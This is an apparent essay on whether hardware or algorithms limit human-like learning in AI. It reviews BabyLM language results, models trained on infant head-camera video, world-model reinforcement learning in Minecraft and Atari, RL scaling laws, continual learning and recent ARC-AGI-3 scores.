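ELC-BERT differed from the organisers' baseline models in both design and compute. It was built on LTG-BERT, a network that combines several earlier improvements to the standard design, and it also lets each layer draw on the outputs of all the layers before it. Its makers trained it for more than 450 passes over the 100 million words and more than 2,000 passes over the 10 million words, while the baselines got 20 passes. The extra connections between layers probably mattered little, since Hu, Mueller and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge*, cite later work that got similar scores without them. The first round's results can't separate how much LTG-BERT's design and the long training each contributed to the rest of ELC-BERT's advantage over the baselines.

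One entry, Contextualizer, did compare two methods at about the same compute. It won a track that also allowed data other than language. It built new training examples by combining passages from different places, and did this forty times for each passage. The resulting model did better than one trained forty times on the original examples, so the improvement came from how the program arranged the text.

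Many entrants instead tried to improve the order of the training text. Adults tend to speak to small children in simple sentences, so a model might also learn better if it starts with simple ones. In 2023, 13 of the 31 teams tried a curriculum of this kind. They sorted sentences by length, word frequency, grammatical complexity or how badly another model predicted them, and some teams gradually enlarged the vocabulary. Most found no consistent improvement. One team systematically tested a wide range of curricula and found none that helped consistently. In 2024, entries with a curriculum scored 3.6 points lower than others, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

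These results are evidence against the idea that developmental learning mainly requires starting with easy material. They are weaker evidence about what parents do, because a parent adjusts to what a particular child has just understood, whereas most of these programs sorted the text by a fixed measure of difficulty.

GPT-BERT, which won both tracks in 2024, used a new training objective. Language models usually learn either to predict the next word or to fill in words hidden in the middle of a passage. GPT-BERT learns both with a single network, and it worked best with about seven times as much training on hidden words as on next-word prediction. Trained on 100 million words, it scored 86.1 percent on BLiMP, 2.5 points below people. The best baseline scored 69.2 percent.

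Hu and colleagues also found that entries with more training compute scored higher. Among models with the same type of network in the same track, a tenfold increase in compute was associated with an average score about 3 or 6 points higher, depending on whether the regression used a decimal or natural logarithm. A new training objective was associated with a gain of 4.5 points, a new architecture with 3.5, and a specially built dataset with 4.8. But these last three figures were not adjusted for compute. Teams with good ideas may also have trained for longer, in which case the figures overstate the effect of those ideas.

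The models learned little about the world, even with more compute or new designs. GPT-BERT had the best score on EWoK, 58.4 percent, where guessing would score 50. Hu and colleagues suggest that the text may not contain the necessary knowledge, or that current networks learn grammar more easily than facts about objects and people.

### Ten passes at most

In 2025 the organisers of the BabyLM Challenge limited how many words a model may process, counting repeats, to 1 billion for the Strict track and 100 million for Strict-Small. This equals ten passes over each track's full allowance of training text. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for the limit: children do not hear every sentence dozens or hundreds of times, and unlimited training gave an advantage to groups with more computers.

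New designs brought little improvement under this limit. The organisers retrained GPT-BERT with ten passes as a baseline, and its best version averaged 63.0 on the language tests. No new entry in the Strict track beat it, and the best of them, a diffusion model that learns to restore heavily masked text, scored 58.4. In Strict-Small, the winner beat the best baseline by one point, 58.3 to 57.3, without training on more text. The gain came from a new objective that concentrated training on the words the model predicted worst.

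With the limit in place, entries with more compute no longer scored clearly higher in either track. This suggests that compute had helped in earlier years mostly by allowing more passes over the text. The evidence is weak, however, because Strict had only 7 models and Strict-Small only 15, too few to detect a modest effect.

The entries use very little compute compared with a child's brain. The larger GPT-BERT baseline has about 120 million parameters and trained on 1.6 billion tokens, counting repeats. Its training took roughly 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP, which a current AI chip could perform in about twenty minutes at full speed. At Carlsmith's central estimate, a twelve-year-old's brain has performed more than 300,000 times as much computation.

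The organisers, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, explain in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) that they limit how much text a model reads but not how much compute it uses, partly because entries probably don't exceed the computation available to a child. An entrant can still use more compute per word by using a larger network or by passing the text through the same layers several times, as in *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026). The 2026 round keeps the text limit and adds a track in English, Dutch and Chinese. Its workshop is due in late October.

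The models also can't pick up a task from a few examples in a prompt, as larger language models can. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier research that found the internal circuits for this ability form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, more than the limit allows. A child can often learn a simple game from one or two demonstrations, so good grammar scores make these models look closer to a child than they are.

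### Head cameras and Orhan's extrapolations

Psychologists record what young children see by mounting small cameras on the children's heads. For the SAYCam collection, three children wore a camera for an hour or two about once a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months, producing 400 to 500 hours of video. BabyView, the largest collection of this kind, contains over 860 hours from more than thirty children. That is about three months of one child's waking experience, at ten hours a day.

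Emin Orhan, a researcher at New York University, estimated how much video of this kind a standard algorithm would need to recognise objects as well as people do. He used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, as the test. People can name the object in at least 90 percent of these photographs if they get five guesses. In *How much human-like visual experience do current self-supervised learning algorithms need* (2021), he extrapolated from models trained on about 54 days of video and estimated that matching people would take between a million and a billion years of video. This looked like overwhelming evidence that the algorithms were the problem.

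But he had kept the networks and the images small. Two years later, Orhan (2023), in *Scaling may be all you need for achieving human-level object recognition capacity*, reported on 78 models that varied in three ways:

- They trained on between half an hour and 5,000 hours of video. About three quarters of it came from adults with head cameras and a tenth from SAYCam.
- They had between 22 million and 633 million parameters.
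- They worked with images of between 224 and 476 pixels on each side.

All of them used the same simple objective. The program hid 80 percent of each image, and the network learned to fill in the rest. Orhan then gave each model a short course of training on labelled photographs, using either 1 or 2 percent of ImageNet's training set, and fitted this formula to the results:

accuracy = (a₁ log n + b₁) × (a₂ log d + b₂) × (a₃ log r + b₃)

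Here n is the amount of video, d the number of parameters, r the number of pixels in an image, and the other letters are constants he estimated from the data. Because the formula multiplies the three brackets together, each extra hour of video helps more when the network is large and the images are sharp. The first line below describes his largest actual model, and the others are extrapolations.

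| | Video | Parameters | Image side | Accuracy, 1% of labels | Accuracy, 2% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 0.6 years | 0.6 billion | 476 pixels | 59.8% | 71.4% |
| Everything doubled | 1.2 years | 1.3 billion | 672 pixels | 71.8% | 83.1% |
| Everything quadrupled | 2.3 years | 2.5 billion | 952 pixels | 83.5% | 93.6% |

Orhan concluded that an ordinary algorithm could reach human accuracy with a human amount of experience. When he used the same method with a small network and small images, he again estimated that reaching human accuracy would take between 1 million and 100 million years of experience. Quadrupling the number of images, the pixels per image and the parameters would take about 64 times the compute of his largest run, if the number of passes stayed the same. On these figures, a moderate increase in compute could replace an impossible amount of experience. This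 supports hardware as the limit much better than anything in the language experiments does.

The extrapolation has several weaknesses. It reaches 90 percent only with the larger set of labels. The accuracy it predicts would pass 100 percent if everything doubled once more, so the formula has to fail near the level Orhan wanted to predict. He does report broadly similar results with two other formulas. Sharper images require more compute, but they also give the learner more information about each scene.

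His years are also longer than a child's, because he counts 24 hours of video a day. A child awake for ten hours a day would need about five and a half years to see his 2.3 years of video. For a harder test with distorted and unusual versions of the photographs, he predicted that multiplying everything by 25 would give 70.6 percent accuracy, slightly below the human average of 72.3 percent. This would require more than 15,000 times the compute of his largest run and 14.2 years of continuous video, which someone awake for sixteen hours a day would need 21 years to see.

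Extrapolations from one child's video can also be too pessimistic. Orhan and colleagues used about 200 hours from one SAYCam child to predict how well models trained on more video would recognise actions. The models in *HVM-1* (2024), trained on nearly 5,000 hours, did significantly better than predicted. This may be because their video came from many people and was more varied, but the training also differed in small ways.

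### Matching words to what the child sees

A child also has to connect words with things. In 2024, Vong and colleagues tested whether a general learning method could do this with 61 hours of video and speech from one SAYCam child. They used contrastive learning, which trains a network to form similar internal representations of an image and the words spoken at that moment, and dissimilar ones of images and words from different moments. The model learned to match words with objects. In *EgoBabyVLM* (2026), Lin, Rust and colleagues credit this work with showing that such learning is possible, but note that doubts remain about how robust and general it is.

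Their own results give reason for doubt. They trained one contrastive and one generative type of model on four collections of similar size, and tested them with about 3,700 questions on nouns, adjectives and grammar. Every question used words from the model's own training data, so unfamiliar words can't explain the failures. Models trained on neatly matched photographs and captions came close to CLIP, a well-known contrastive model trained on a huge number of web images. Both types scored near chance when trained on the infant video in BabyView.

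Lin and colleagues trace the difference to how rarely the speech describes the picture. A father may ask about lunch while his daughter is looking at the dog. To measure this, they used a trained model to score how well each utterance matched its own image, then shuffled the pairs and scored them again. A larger gap between the two sets of scores means the words relate more closely to the pictures. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was 0.92 for captioned photographs, 0.19 for instructional videos and only 0.01 for BabyView.

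The greater success with captions can't be due to much more data, because the collections were similar in size. Yet children learn from speech like that in BabyView, which suggests that they use a method these models lack. The experiment did not test whether a thousand times the compute would help. Lin and colleagues have opened a competition in which entrants may train only on BabyView. If entries come much closer to the performance of models trained on the web, the researchers will take that as evidence that the main obstacle was the algorithm, not the amount of data.

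A child may also succeed because she has information the camera does not record, such as which object she is touching when her mother names it. If so, a better algorithm applied to the same video would solve only part of the problem.

### A world model from infant video

The clearest success with infant video so far is in learning about objects and motion, without any words. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, trained a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, on the 868 hours of BabyView. The network receives one complete frame and a random tenth of another from less than half a second later, and must predict the rest of the second frame. Because the first frame already shows what everything looks like, the few visible patches of the second add little except information about how the camera and the objects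 have moved, so the network learns to treat appearance and motion separately.

After training, a program queries the network by making small changes to its input. To find the outline of a cup, the program shifts one patch of the cup and has the network predict the whole frame. Whatever moves with the patch in the predicted frame belongs to the cup. Other simple changes show how each point is moving or how far away an object is, and none of these tasks needs labelled examples.

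Their model did well against systems that other developers had built for particular tasks:

- It was competitive with specialised systems at tracking the movement of points in real videos.
- It judged which of two points was further away with over 90 percent accuracy, ahead of large models such as GPT-4o. It had an advantage here, because it worked from two views of the scene, as a person with two eyes does, while most of its rivals judged depth from one.
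- It outlined objects about as well as some systems trained on labelled images, though not as well as the best one.
- It was right almost every time about what happens when a hand pushes, lifts or removes an object.

Aw and colleagues also trained the model on only 132 hours of video from a single child, about two weeks of waking life. It did nearly as well on most tasks, even when trained on the video in a single pass, roughly in the order the child had lived it.

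The improvement came largely from the objective. When Aw and colleagues hid equal shares of both frames instead, using the same network and video, performance fell substantially. Results also got worse on every task when they replaced their method of getting answers with a simpler one that compares the network's internal features. V-JEPA2, a leading video model, passed nearly all the physical tests after training on its usual large collection of video, but not after training on BabyView. More varied data made up for V-JEPA2's lack of an objective suited to infant video.

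This is good evidence that a better algorithm can greatly reduce the experience a model needs. It doesn't show that such an algorithm is easy to find, because people devised the objective and wrote the programs that extract the answers. Aw and colleagues suggest that evolution may have built similar circuits into the brain. If so, the outer loop would have to find them too.

The model's abilities are also narrow. It works with two frames at a time, so it can't keep track of a toy that has disappeared behind a sofa. It can't name anything, and its predictions blur when several futures are possible.

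### Comparing models with children of a given age

A model could pass the same tests as a three-year-old without developing like one. Some newer benchmarks therefore compare how models and children learn over time. DevBench, which BabyLM used for models that learn from text and images, includes tasks that children master at different stages, such as picking the picture that fits a word or a sentence. In 2024 the best entry scored 48.1 on it, below the organisers' baseline of 59.5. Since 2025 BabyLM has also required copies of each language model from various points in its training, so that organisers can compare the order in which it learns words with the ages at which children learn them.

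Aw and colleagues tracked their world model in a similar way. It had made 80 percent of its eventual progress in judging depth after 5 percent of its training, in physical reasoning after 9 percent, in tracking motion after 17 percent, and in outlining objects after 70 percent. But these figures depend partly on how hard each test is, and the same tests do not yet exist for infants, so nobody can say whether children develop these abilities in the same order.

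### What a recording leaves out

A model trained on head-camera video learns from the results of a child's choices but makes none of its own. A child can lift a cup to find out what is under it, but the model can learn this only if the recording shows someone lifting the cup. Aw and colleagues' program imitates an action by moving a patch of an image, but the network only predicts the effect, and no real outcome corrects a wrong prediction.

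These models also learn without touch. Aw and colleagues' physical tests leave out weight because a hand can push a light box and a heavy one in much the same way, although anyone pushing both would feel the difference.

A recording also can't reply to the learner, whereas a parent who hears "two mouses" may answer "yes, two mice". In 2025 BabyLM introduced a track in which a large language model could correct or grade a small one as it learned. In the winning entry, the small model completed stories and the large one marked them for coherence, readability and creativity. The small model averaged 54.4 on the language tests, well below the 63.0 that GPT-BERT reached by training on text alone. The organisers have since merged this track into the others, because none of its entries did better than those in the Strict track.

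This is weak evidence about the value of conversation for a child, because the teacher had no face or voice and shared no surroundings with its pupil. It couldn't, for example, hand over a cup while saying "cup".

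## Learning by acting: what world models save and what they cost

A learner that acts can get the experience that recordings leave out, but every attempt takes time, and reinforcement learning usually needs a great many attempts. Practising inside a world model can reduce the number of real attempts, because simulated ones require only computation. Whether hardware limits such a learner then depends on how many simulated steps it needs and how much computation each step takes.

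### Thirteen thousand years of StarCraft

AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft player, reached the top human league in 2019 without using a world model. It first imitated 971,000 human games, or about 18 years of play at ten minutes a game, and then played against versions of itself. A critic of Byrnes has reconstructed the amount of self-play from details that DeepMind published. Twelve learners each took in about 25,000 new game steps a second, a step covered about 0.369 seconds of game time, and training lasted 44 days:

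12 × 25,000 × 0.369 × 44 × 86,400 ≈ 4.2 × 10^11 seconds, or about 13,300 years

A person can become competitive at the game in less than a year. Cotra's figure of 10,000 lifetimes of play matches this reconstruction only if a lifetime of play is about 10,000 hours.

AlphaStar needed so much play partly because it used so little computation per second of play. If its training took 10^23 FLOP, as Cotra estimated, it used about 2.4 × 10^11 FLOP for each second. A brain uses about 4,000 times as much, by Carlsmith's central estimate. Using so little computation per second was a sensible choice for DeepMind, which could run thousands of games at once and had no reason to limit how many it ran.

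### Acting, imagining and acting again

Model-based reinforcement learning uses more computation on each piece of experience. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe a system called DreamerV3 that repeats these steps:

1. The system acts in its environment and stores what it observed, what it did and what reward it got.
2. It trains a world model on the stored experience. This network compresses each observation into a short code, and learns to predict the next code and the next reward from the past and the chosen action.
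3. It starts from a stored moment and generates an imagined sequence. A second network, the actor, chooses the actions, and the world model predicts their results.
4. A third network, the critic, estimates the reward still to come after the sequence ends. The system then adjusts the actor to favour actions that turned out better than the critic expected.
5. The improved actor goes back to the real environment, where new experience corrects the world model's mistakes.

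In practice these steps overlap, and all three networks keep training while the system acts.

An imagined sequence lasts only 16 steps. In the video game Minecraft, that is less than a second of play, while an experienced player takes about 20 minutes to find a diamond. The critic makes up for much of this difference. Once it has learned that an iron pickaxe often leads to a diamond, it assigns a high value to having the pickaxe, so the actor can learn to make one without imagining the whole search for a diamond.

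DreamerV3 collected diamonds in Minecraft without any human examples, which no earlier system had done. It needed up to 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play, which took nine days on a single GPU. Running at top speed for that long, the GPU would perform 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP, so training used at most 5 × 10^13 FLOP for each second of play. This is up to 200 times AlphaStar's figure, though the two games are too different for a close comparison.

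Hafner and colleagues also found that, within one algorithm, using more computation can reduce the amount of experience a system needs. They trained networks of 12 million to 400 million parameters on two tasks and varied how many updates the system made per step of real experience. Larger networks scored higher and needed less interaction, and so did systems that made more updates.

### Two hours of Atari

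The most data-efficient results of that period came from a test called Atari 100k, in which a system gets only two hours of play to learn each of 26 video games. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EfficientZero V2*, added planning to a world model. Before each move, their system tries several actions in its model and simulates the promising ones more often. It also goes back over old experience with its current model, so in the second hour it can still learn from a game it played in the first ten minutes.

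On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1, EfficientZero V2 averaged 2.43, with a median of 1.29. The average is flattering because Breakout, Demon Attack and Asterix supply about half of the total. People still did better on 11 of the 26 games, some of them by a huge margin:

| Game | Human tester | EfficientZero V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 8,503 | 61,810 |
| Demon Attack | 1,971 | 22,774 |
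| Freeway | 29.6 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 42,055 | 1,974 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 100 |

The system tends to fail in games that require long exploration before any reward. If it never finds a reward, it has nothing to practise towards in imagination. The critic who reconstructed AlphaStar's training notes that Agent57, a DeepMind system with a built-in reward for novelty, beat the human standard on all 57 games of a larger Atari collection. Agent57 did not have to learn within two hours, but its result suggests that the right reward can be as important as a good model.

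Planning can take very different amounts of computation. On simulated body-control tasks, the rival system TD-MPC2 performed about as well as EfficientZero V2, but it predicted 9,216 imagined states for each decision, while EfficientZero V2 predicted 32. More imagined trials helped on the harder tasks. But Wang and colleagues also found that their search with 8 trials beat an older method with 50, which means that earlier systems did a lot of unnecessary computation.

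### What people know before they start

A human tester brings prior knowledge to an Atari game, as the experiment with the disguised video game showed. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) changed how a game looked but kept the task the same. They replaced recognisable objects with plain blocks, added distracting blocks, hid which surfaces a player could stand on, and made things with the same function look different. In another version, they turned the game on its side, so that gravity pulled sideways.

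Each kind of change slowed people down. When several of the visual cues disappeared together, players took more than ten times as long, and many resorted to memorising which moves had worked. Dubey and colleagues also tested a learning program on a smaller version of the game. The changes mostly didn't affect it, because it had started without any knowledge of what ladders are for, but it did slow down when similar things no longer looked alike.

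The knowledge people bring to a game can therefore speed them up at least tenfold. The true factor may be larger, since players of the disguised game still knew that objects persist and that space is continuous. But part of the slowdown may come from wrong expectations, which a learner without prior knowledge would not have. A tenfold speedup is enough to change the result of a two-hour contest, but it closes only part of the gap between one year of StarCraft and 13,300 years.

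The most useful knowledge was general, such as expecting objects to matter and things that look alike to behave alike. Children learn much of this before they can talk. A developer could try to give a machine the same start by training a world model on video before the machine has any task to learn.

### Diamonds without playing the game

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, a system that learned Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without interacting with the game during training. It first learned to predict the video from the players' mouse and keyboard actions. It then learned to imitate the players and to recognise when they had completed a task. Finally, it practised inside its world model to improve on what it had learned by imitation.

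| Agent | Human play it learned from | Its own play in the real game | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPT (OpenAI), imitation only | about 270,000 hours, mostly web video | none | Sticks in 53% of games, no pickaxe |
| VPT with reinforcement learning | about 270,000 hours, mostly web video | 194,000 hours | Diamonds |
| DreamerV3 | none | 1,400 hours | Diamonds, with simplified controls |
| Dreamer 4 | 2,541 hours | none | Diamonds in 0.7% of games |

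DreamerV3 needed less experience and less hardware than VPT, which used 720 GPUs for nine days. DreamerV3's controls were easier, which explains some of the difference. Still, a better algorithm can apparently reduce both experience and computation, even though within any one algorithm, reducing one means using more of the other.

Dreamer 4 found diamonds in only 7 of 1,000 hour-long games, but when it succeeded it took about 21 minutes on average, roughly as long as an experienced player. Imagined practice helped most with the difficult steps. It raised the share of games in which the agent obtained an iron pickaxe from 17 to 29 percent, and the share in which it obtained a diamond from zero to 0.7 percent. The researchers supplied the overall plan, however. They wrote a list of 25 subtasks, from collecting logs to mining diamonds, and a program fed them to the agent in order.

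The network has 2 billion parameters and trained on 256 to 1,024 of Google's TPU v5p chips. Hafner and colleagues don't report the total training compute, but 256 of these chips at full speed perform about 10^22 FLOP in a day, or 10^15 for every second of recorded play. One day of training at that rate would match Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computation per second of experience. Dreamer 4 still played much worse than the people it learned from. The comparison is unfair because those people had a lifetime of other knowledge, but it suggests that more computation per second of experience won't produce human learning by itself.

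A better design also made generating imagined video much faster. An ordinary video model of this kind needed 64 rounds of calculation for each frame and produced 0.8 frames a second on one H100, a leading AI chip of 2023. A training method that gets a good frame in 4 rounds, combined with a more efficient network, raised the speed to 21 frames a second and improved the picture quality. Matching that speed with the old design would have taken about 27 chips.

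Even so, a world model running on one chip can barely simulate Minecraft as fast as a home computer runs the real game, at 20 frames a second. Imagined play in Minecraft therefore takes more computing power than real play. World models are worth using when real experience is slow, expensive or dangerous. This also helps explain why AI companies have mostly trained language models to write code and solve mathematics problems without world models, since a computer can run the program or check the answer directly.

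A person could complete 14 of 16 small tasks inside Dreamer 4's imagined world, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. However, the model's memory covers only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason. More computation might extend the memory, but an actor that practises against a wrong prediction learns the wrong thing and can't correct it without access to the real game.

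Another way to save computation would be to imagine in larger steps. A person planning a trip to the shops thinks of leaving the house and catching the bus, not every footstep. In the discussion with Byrnes, one reader called this temporal abstraction and argued that few world models connect it properly to the choice of actions. Dreamer 4 imagines play in steps of a twentieth of a second, and getting to a diamond takes about 24,000 of them. A system that could imagine "make a pickaxe" as one step would need far fewer, but researchers would have to find an algorithm for it.

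### How returns grow with compute

Researchers found scaling laws for reinforcement learning later than for language models, partly because scores are a poor measure of progress. An agent may score nothing in a game for a long time and then gain many points by learning one new skill, so its average score changes unevenly as training increases. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, replaced the score with the least training compute needed to produce an equally good agent. Measured this way, performance followed a power law in both network size and the amount of interaction.

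Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, tested whether such laws can predict larger runs. They used a standard algorithm without a world model on two games, one of them Craftax, a simplified relative of Minecraft. To compare two agents, they gave both the same set of game worlds and counted the higher score in each as a win. They converted the wins into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players, and fitted this formula for Craftax, where C is the training compute in FLOP:

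Elo = 223.86 × log₁₀ C − 1,987

Every tenfold increase in compute adds about 224 points, enough for an agent to beat one with a tenth of the compute in about 78 percent of worlds. The formula came from runs of up to 10^17 FLOP and was quite accurate at 10^18. At 10^19, the agent scored 81 points below the prediction, so the gains may be starting to slow.

The largest agent scored 54.0 percent on Craftax, compared with 20.6 for the previous best published result, but it used 135 billion frames of play where the earlier result used 4 billion. A person making one move a second without stopping would need more than 4,000 years to make 135 billion moves. The computation was small by comparison, at 10^19 FLOP, which a single current AI chip could perform in about three hours at full speed.

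Zheng and colleagues also worked out how best to divide a compute budget. Total compute, C, is the computation per frame multiplied by the number of frames. In Craftax, the best computation per frame grows as C^0.43, and the number of frames therefore grows as about C^0.57. A laboratory with a hundred times the compute should therefore use a network that needs about 7 times as much computation per frame and give it about 14 times as much experience. A fast simulator can supply that experience, but a learner in the real world soon runs short of it as hardware is added.

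The underlying progress was not smooth. In one range of compute budgets, a larger network beat a smaller one, then lost to it, then won again. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the agents were replacing one skill with another. The agents had first learned to fight, but they stopped once they found the way into the next level, because they no longer had to. Replacing a skill needs no extra network capacity, so the smaller network benefited from seeing more frames for the same compute. Children, by contrast, normally keep earlier skills such as grasping when they learn to run.

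For this reason the researchers doubt that one scaling law will hold for every environment. They also tested only one algorithm and varied only the width of the networks, so we can't tell from their results whether deeper networks or world models would perform better with the same compute. An Elo rating only ranks agents against each other, so we can't use it to work out how much compute would be enough for a particular skill, such as driving a car.

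### Thirty hours of driving lessons

Driving is the most familiar case in which people seem to learn from far less experience than machines. A teenager needs about 30 hours of practice. According to the critic who reconstructed AlphaStar's training, Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles without a driver, and Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised system. At 30 miles an hour, 10 billion miles would take about 38,000 years of nonstop driving. The companies may not have trained on all of these miles.

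The teenager has also had a childhood, so Byrnes's fair comparison gives a general algorithm one too, in virtual worlds, before its 30 hours of lessons. He argues that no existing algorithm could learn to drive this way. The critic replies that the network wouldn't fit in the 16 GB of memory in a Tesla's computer. A leading language model often runs on eight chips with about 1,128 GB between them, 70 times as much. But only the network that steers has to fit in the car. Both companies already train their driving systems inside learned world models, which can be as large as a data centre allows.

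This explains part of the companies' trouble, but it doesn't fully answer Byrnes. To demonstrate such a learner, nobody would need to put it in a car. A laboratory could run it in a data centre and have it drive in a simulator. We can roughly estimate the cost from the critic's own guess, a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 with over a thousand times the memory of the Tesla computer:

- 16,000 GB holds about 32 trillion parameters at four bits each.
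- Learning from one decision takes about 6 FLOP per parameter, or 1.9 × 10^14 FLOP.
- Planning with 32 imagined states takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each state, or 2 × 10^15 FLOP.
- Ten decisions a second for eighteen years come to about 5.7 × 10^9 decisions.

The total is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, somewhat less than GPT-4's training used. This assumes that each decision takes one pass through the network for each state and that the system learns from its experience only once. Going over that experience ten times would add about another 10^25. The largest training runs of 2025 used over twenty times the combined amount, so a leading company could run the experiment if it expected success.

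The lack of a demonstration is therefore better evidence of a missing algorithm than of a hardware shortage. It isn't conclusive, because a car company gains little from a driving system it can't install in its cars, and an AI company may have better uses for the chips. The critic agrees that some ideas are missing, including a way to train a world model whose knowledge carries over to new situations.

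Waymo and Tesla already use world models, which supports either side. The critic concludes that the small computer in the car must be the problem. But the problem could also be that today's world models don't capture what lets a teenager transfer eighteen years of experience to a new task.

### Why robots learn slowly

An hour of practice with a real cup takes a robot an hour, and neither faster chips nor better algorithms can change that. Hafner and colleagues list other difficulties: a half-trained robot can be dangerous, somebody has to put the objects back after every attempt, and somebody or something has to judge in real time whether the attempt succeeded.

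Wang and colleagues cite a robot-hand controller that needed nearly 100 million interactions to learn to turn objects of many shapes. At ten interactions a second, one robot would need almost four months of continuous work. At five frames a second, it would need about 860 years to collect the Craftax agent's 135 billion frames. A thousand robots working day and night could collect them in about ten months, but someone would have to buy, repair and supervise the robots. Simulation avoids most of this, although Wang and colleagues note that simulators for everyday housework are hard to build.

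A learned world model could replace a hand-built simulator. Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4's world model on 180 hours of robot video. People could then steer the simulated robot to pick up objects, flip a bowl or move a towel. The experiment tested the quality of the simulation, but not whether practising in it would make a robot better at handling real objects.

Most of the video may not have to come from robots. Hafner and colleagues gave the Minecraft model all 2,541 hours of video but the matching mouse and keyboard actions for only 100 of them. The model still gained 85 to 100 percent of the benefit of having all the actions, depending on how picture accuracy was measured. When the actions came only from the game's ordinary landscape, it also learned to predict their effects in two very different regions that it had seen only in unlabelled video. If the same holds outside games,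 a robot could learn how the world behaves from videos of people and would need its own practice mainly to learn what its movements do.

That would turn much of the shortage of robot experience back into a shortage of computing power, since video is plentiful but training on it takes a lot of compute. The robot would still have to learn about weight and touch from its own practice.

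## Learning that continues during use

Like a child, a robot that has to learn about weight and touch from practice must keep learning, even after it leaves the laboratory. Most AI models stop learning before release, when their developers fix the network's parameters.

### Forgetting, and losing the ability to learn

Two problems tend to arise when a developer simply keeps training a network on new material. The network may lose earlier skills, because training changes the same weights that store them. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The network may also get worse at learning anything new, which they call loss of plasticity.

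The usual way to protect against forgetting is to train on the old material again along with the new. Developers with a lot of new data often discard the network and train another from scratch on everything. This uses extra hardware to make up for a weak algorithm. A twenty-year childhood lasts about 7,300 days and takes 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP at Carlsmith's central estimate, if the learner can carry on each morning from where it stopped. If it had to start again every night and relearn its whole life so far, it would need 1 + 2 + … + 7,300 days' worth of computation, about 3,650 times as much. That is 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP, more than four times the largest training runs of 2025. Retraining once a year would take about ten times the compute of one childhood, a third of what GPT-4's training used, but the learner would wait up to a year to benefit from anything new.

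Some remedies for forgetting require fewer resources. In 2025 researchers at Meta taught a language model new facts and then tested it on questions it could answer before. Its score fell by 89 percent when they trained all the weights in the ordinary way. It fell by only 11 percent when they gave the network a large bank of memory slots and changed just the few slots most relevant to the new facts.

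A less familiar problem is loss of plasticity, in which a network gets worse at learning new tasks as it keeps training. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, demonstrated it with 1,000 classes of photographs from ImageNet. They trained one network on a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell two classes apart, such as cats and houses. The tasks did not get harder, so a falling score meant the network was getting worse at learning. It classified up to 88 percent of the photographs correctly on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task it did about as well as, or worse than, a network with no intermediate layers.

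Another of their experiments separated this from forgetting by having a network keep practising old classes of picture as it learned new ones. The network started with five classes and received five more at a time, up to 100. At first its earlier training helped it do better than a network trained from scratch on the same classes. After 40 classes it began to fall behind, and by the end it was 5 percent less accurate.

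A system that learns by acting can lose plasticity even when its environment stays the same, because changes in its behaviour change the data it learns from. Dohare and colleagues used a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to teach a simulated ant to walk. The ant improved for about 3 million training steps, then got worse, and after 20 million steps it failed every time.

In these networks, many units had almost stopped responding, and the weights often kept growing. Weight decay, the setting that Kim and colleagues raised to save data, helped in many cases. Continual backpropagation, which resets a tiny fraction of the least-used units to random values at each training step, worked best. Networks trained this way kept learning for as long as the experiments lasted. Resetting a few units takes very little computation, so an algorithm can overcome this obstacle without much extra computing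 power, at least in small networks.

Demonstrating that networks lose plasticity, the ability to keep learning, took far more compute than fixing the problem. The experiments used 1,000 to 10,000 times the computation needed to train one network. Dohare and colleagues ruled out a similar study of large language models because a single training run costs millions of dollars. Researchers are still looking for the cause of the loss. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) cites explanations based on dormant units, on the curvature of the error surface that training descends, and on a collapse in the number of directions in which training can usefully change the network.

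### Learning within the context window

AI companies mostly avoid both problems by keeping the weights fixed during use. A model can use anything in its context window, the text it can take into account at once, so a user can teach it a new card game by explaining the rules. When the window fills up, a program can summarise the older part, or the model can write notes and read them later. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares such a model to a person with anterograde amnesia, who remembers life before the illness and the last few minutes but can't form new long-term memories.

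A long context also takes a lot of computation, because a standard language model compares each new token with every earlier one. The number of comparisons therefore grows with the square of the context's length. A context of 128,000 tokens holds about as many words as a child hears in a week. The 100 million words a child hears by age twelve would make a context about 1,000 times as long, which would require about a million times as many comparisons. Adding hardware alone is thus an expensive way to extend this kind of memory to a whole childhood.

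### Unfamiliar games

Over shorter periods, learning in context now works extremely well. The best evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple turn-based games from ARC Prize, a foundation that designs tests of AI. Nobody tells players the rules or the goal, so they have to explore, work out what each action does, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to get there. People can solve every game. An AI system's score depends partly on how few actions it needs compared with people.

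ARC Prize (2026) put the best AI score on ARC-AGI-3 at 0.26 percent when it launched the test in March 2026. A revision of its technical paper the next month raised that figure to 0.50 percent. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

Astra got that score with the Standard harness. A harness is the program that connects a model to a test, and this one lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. Astra scored 99.9 percent with another harness, the Provider Adapter. In that setup, it also kept its private reasoning from one move to the next, and the record was condensed when it grew too long.

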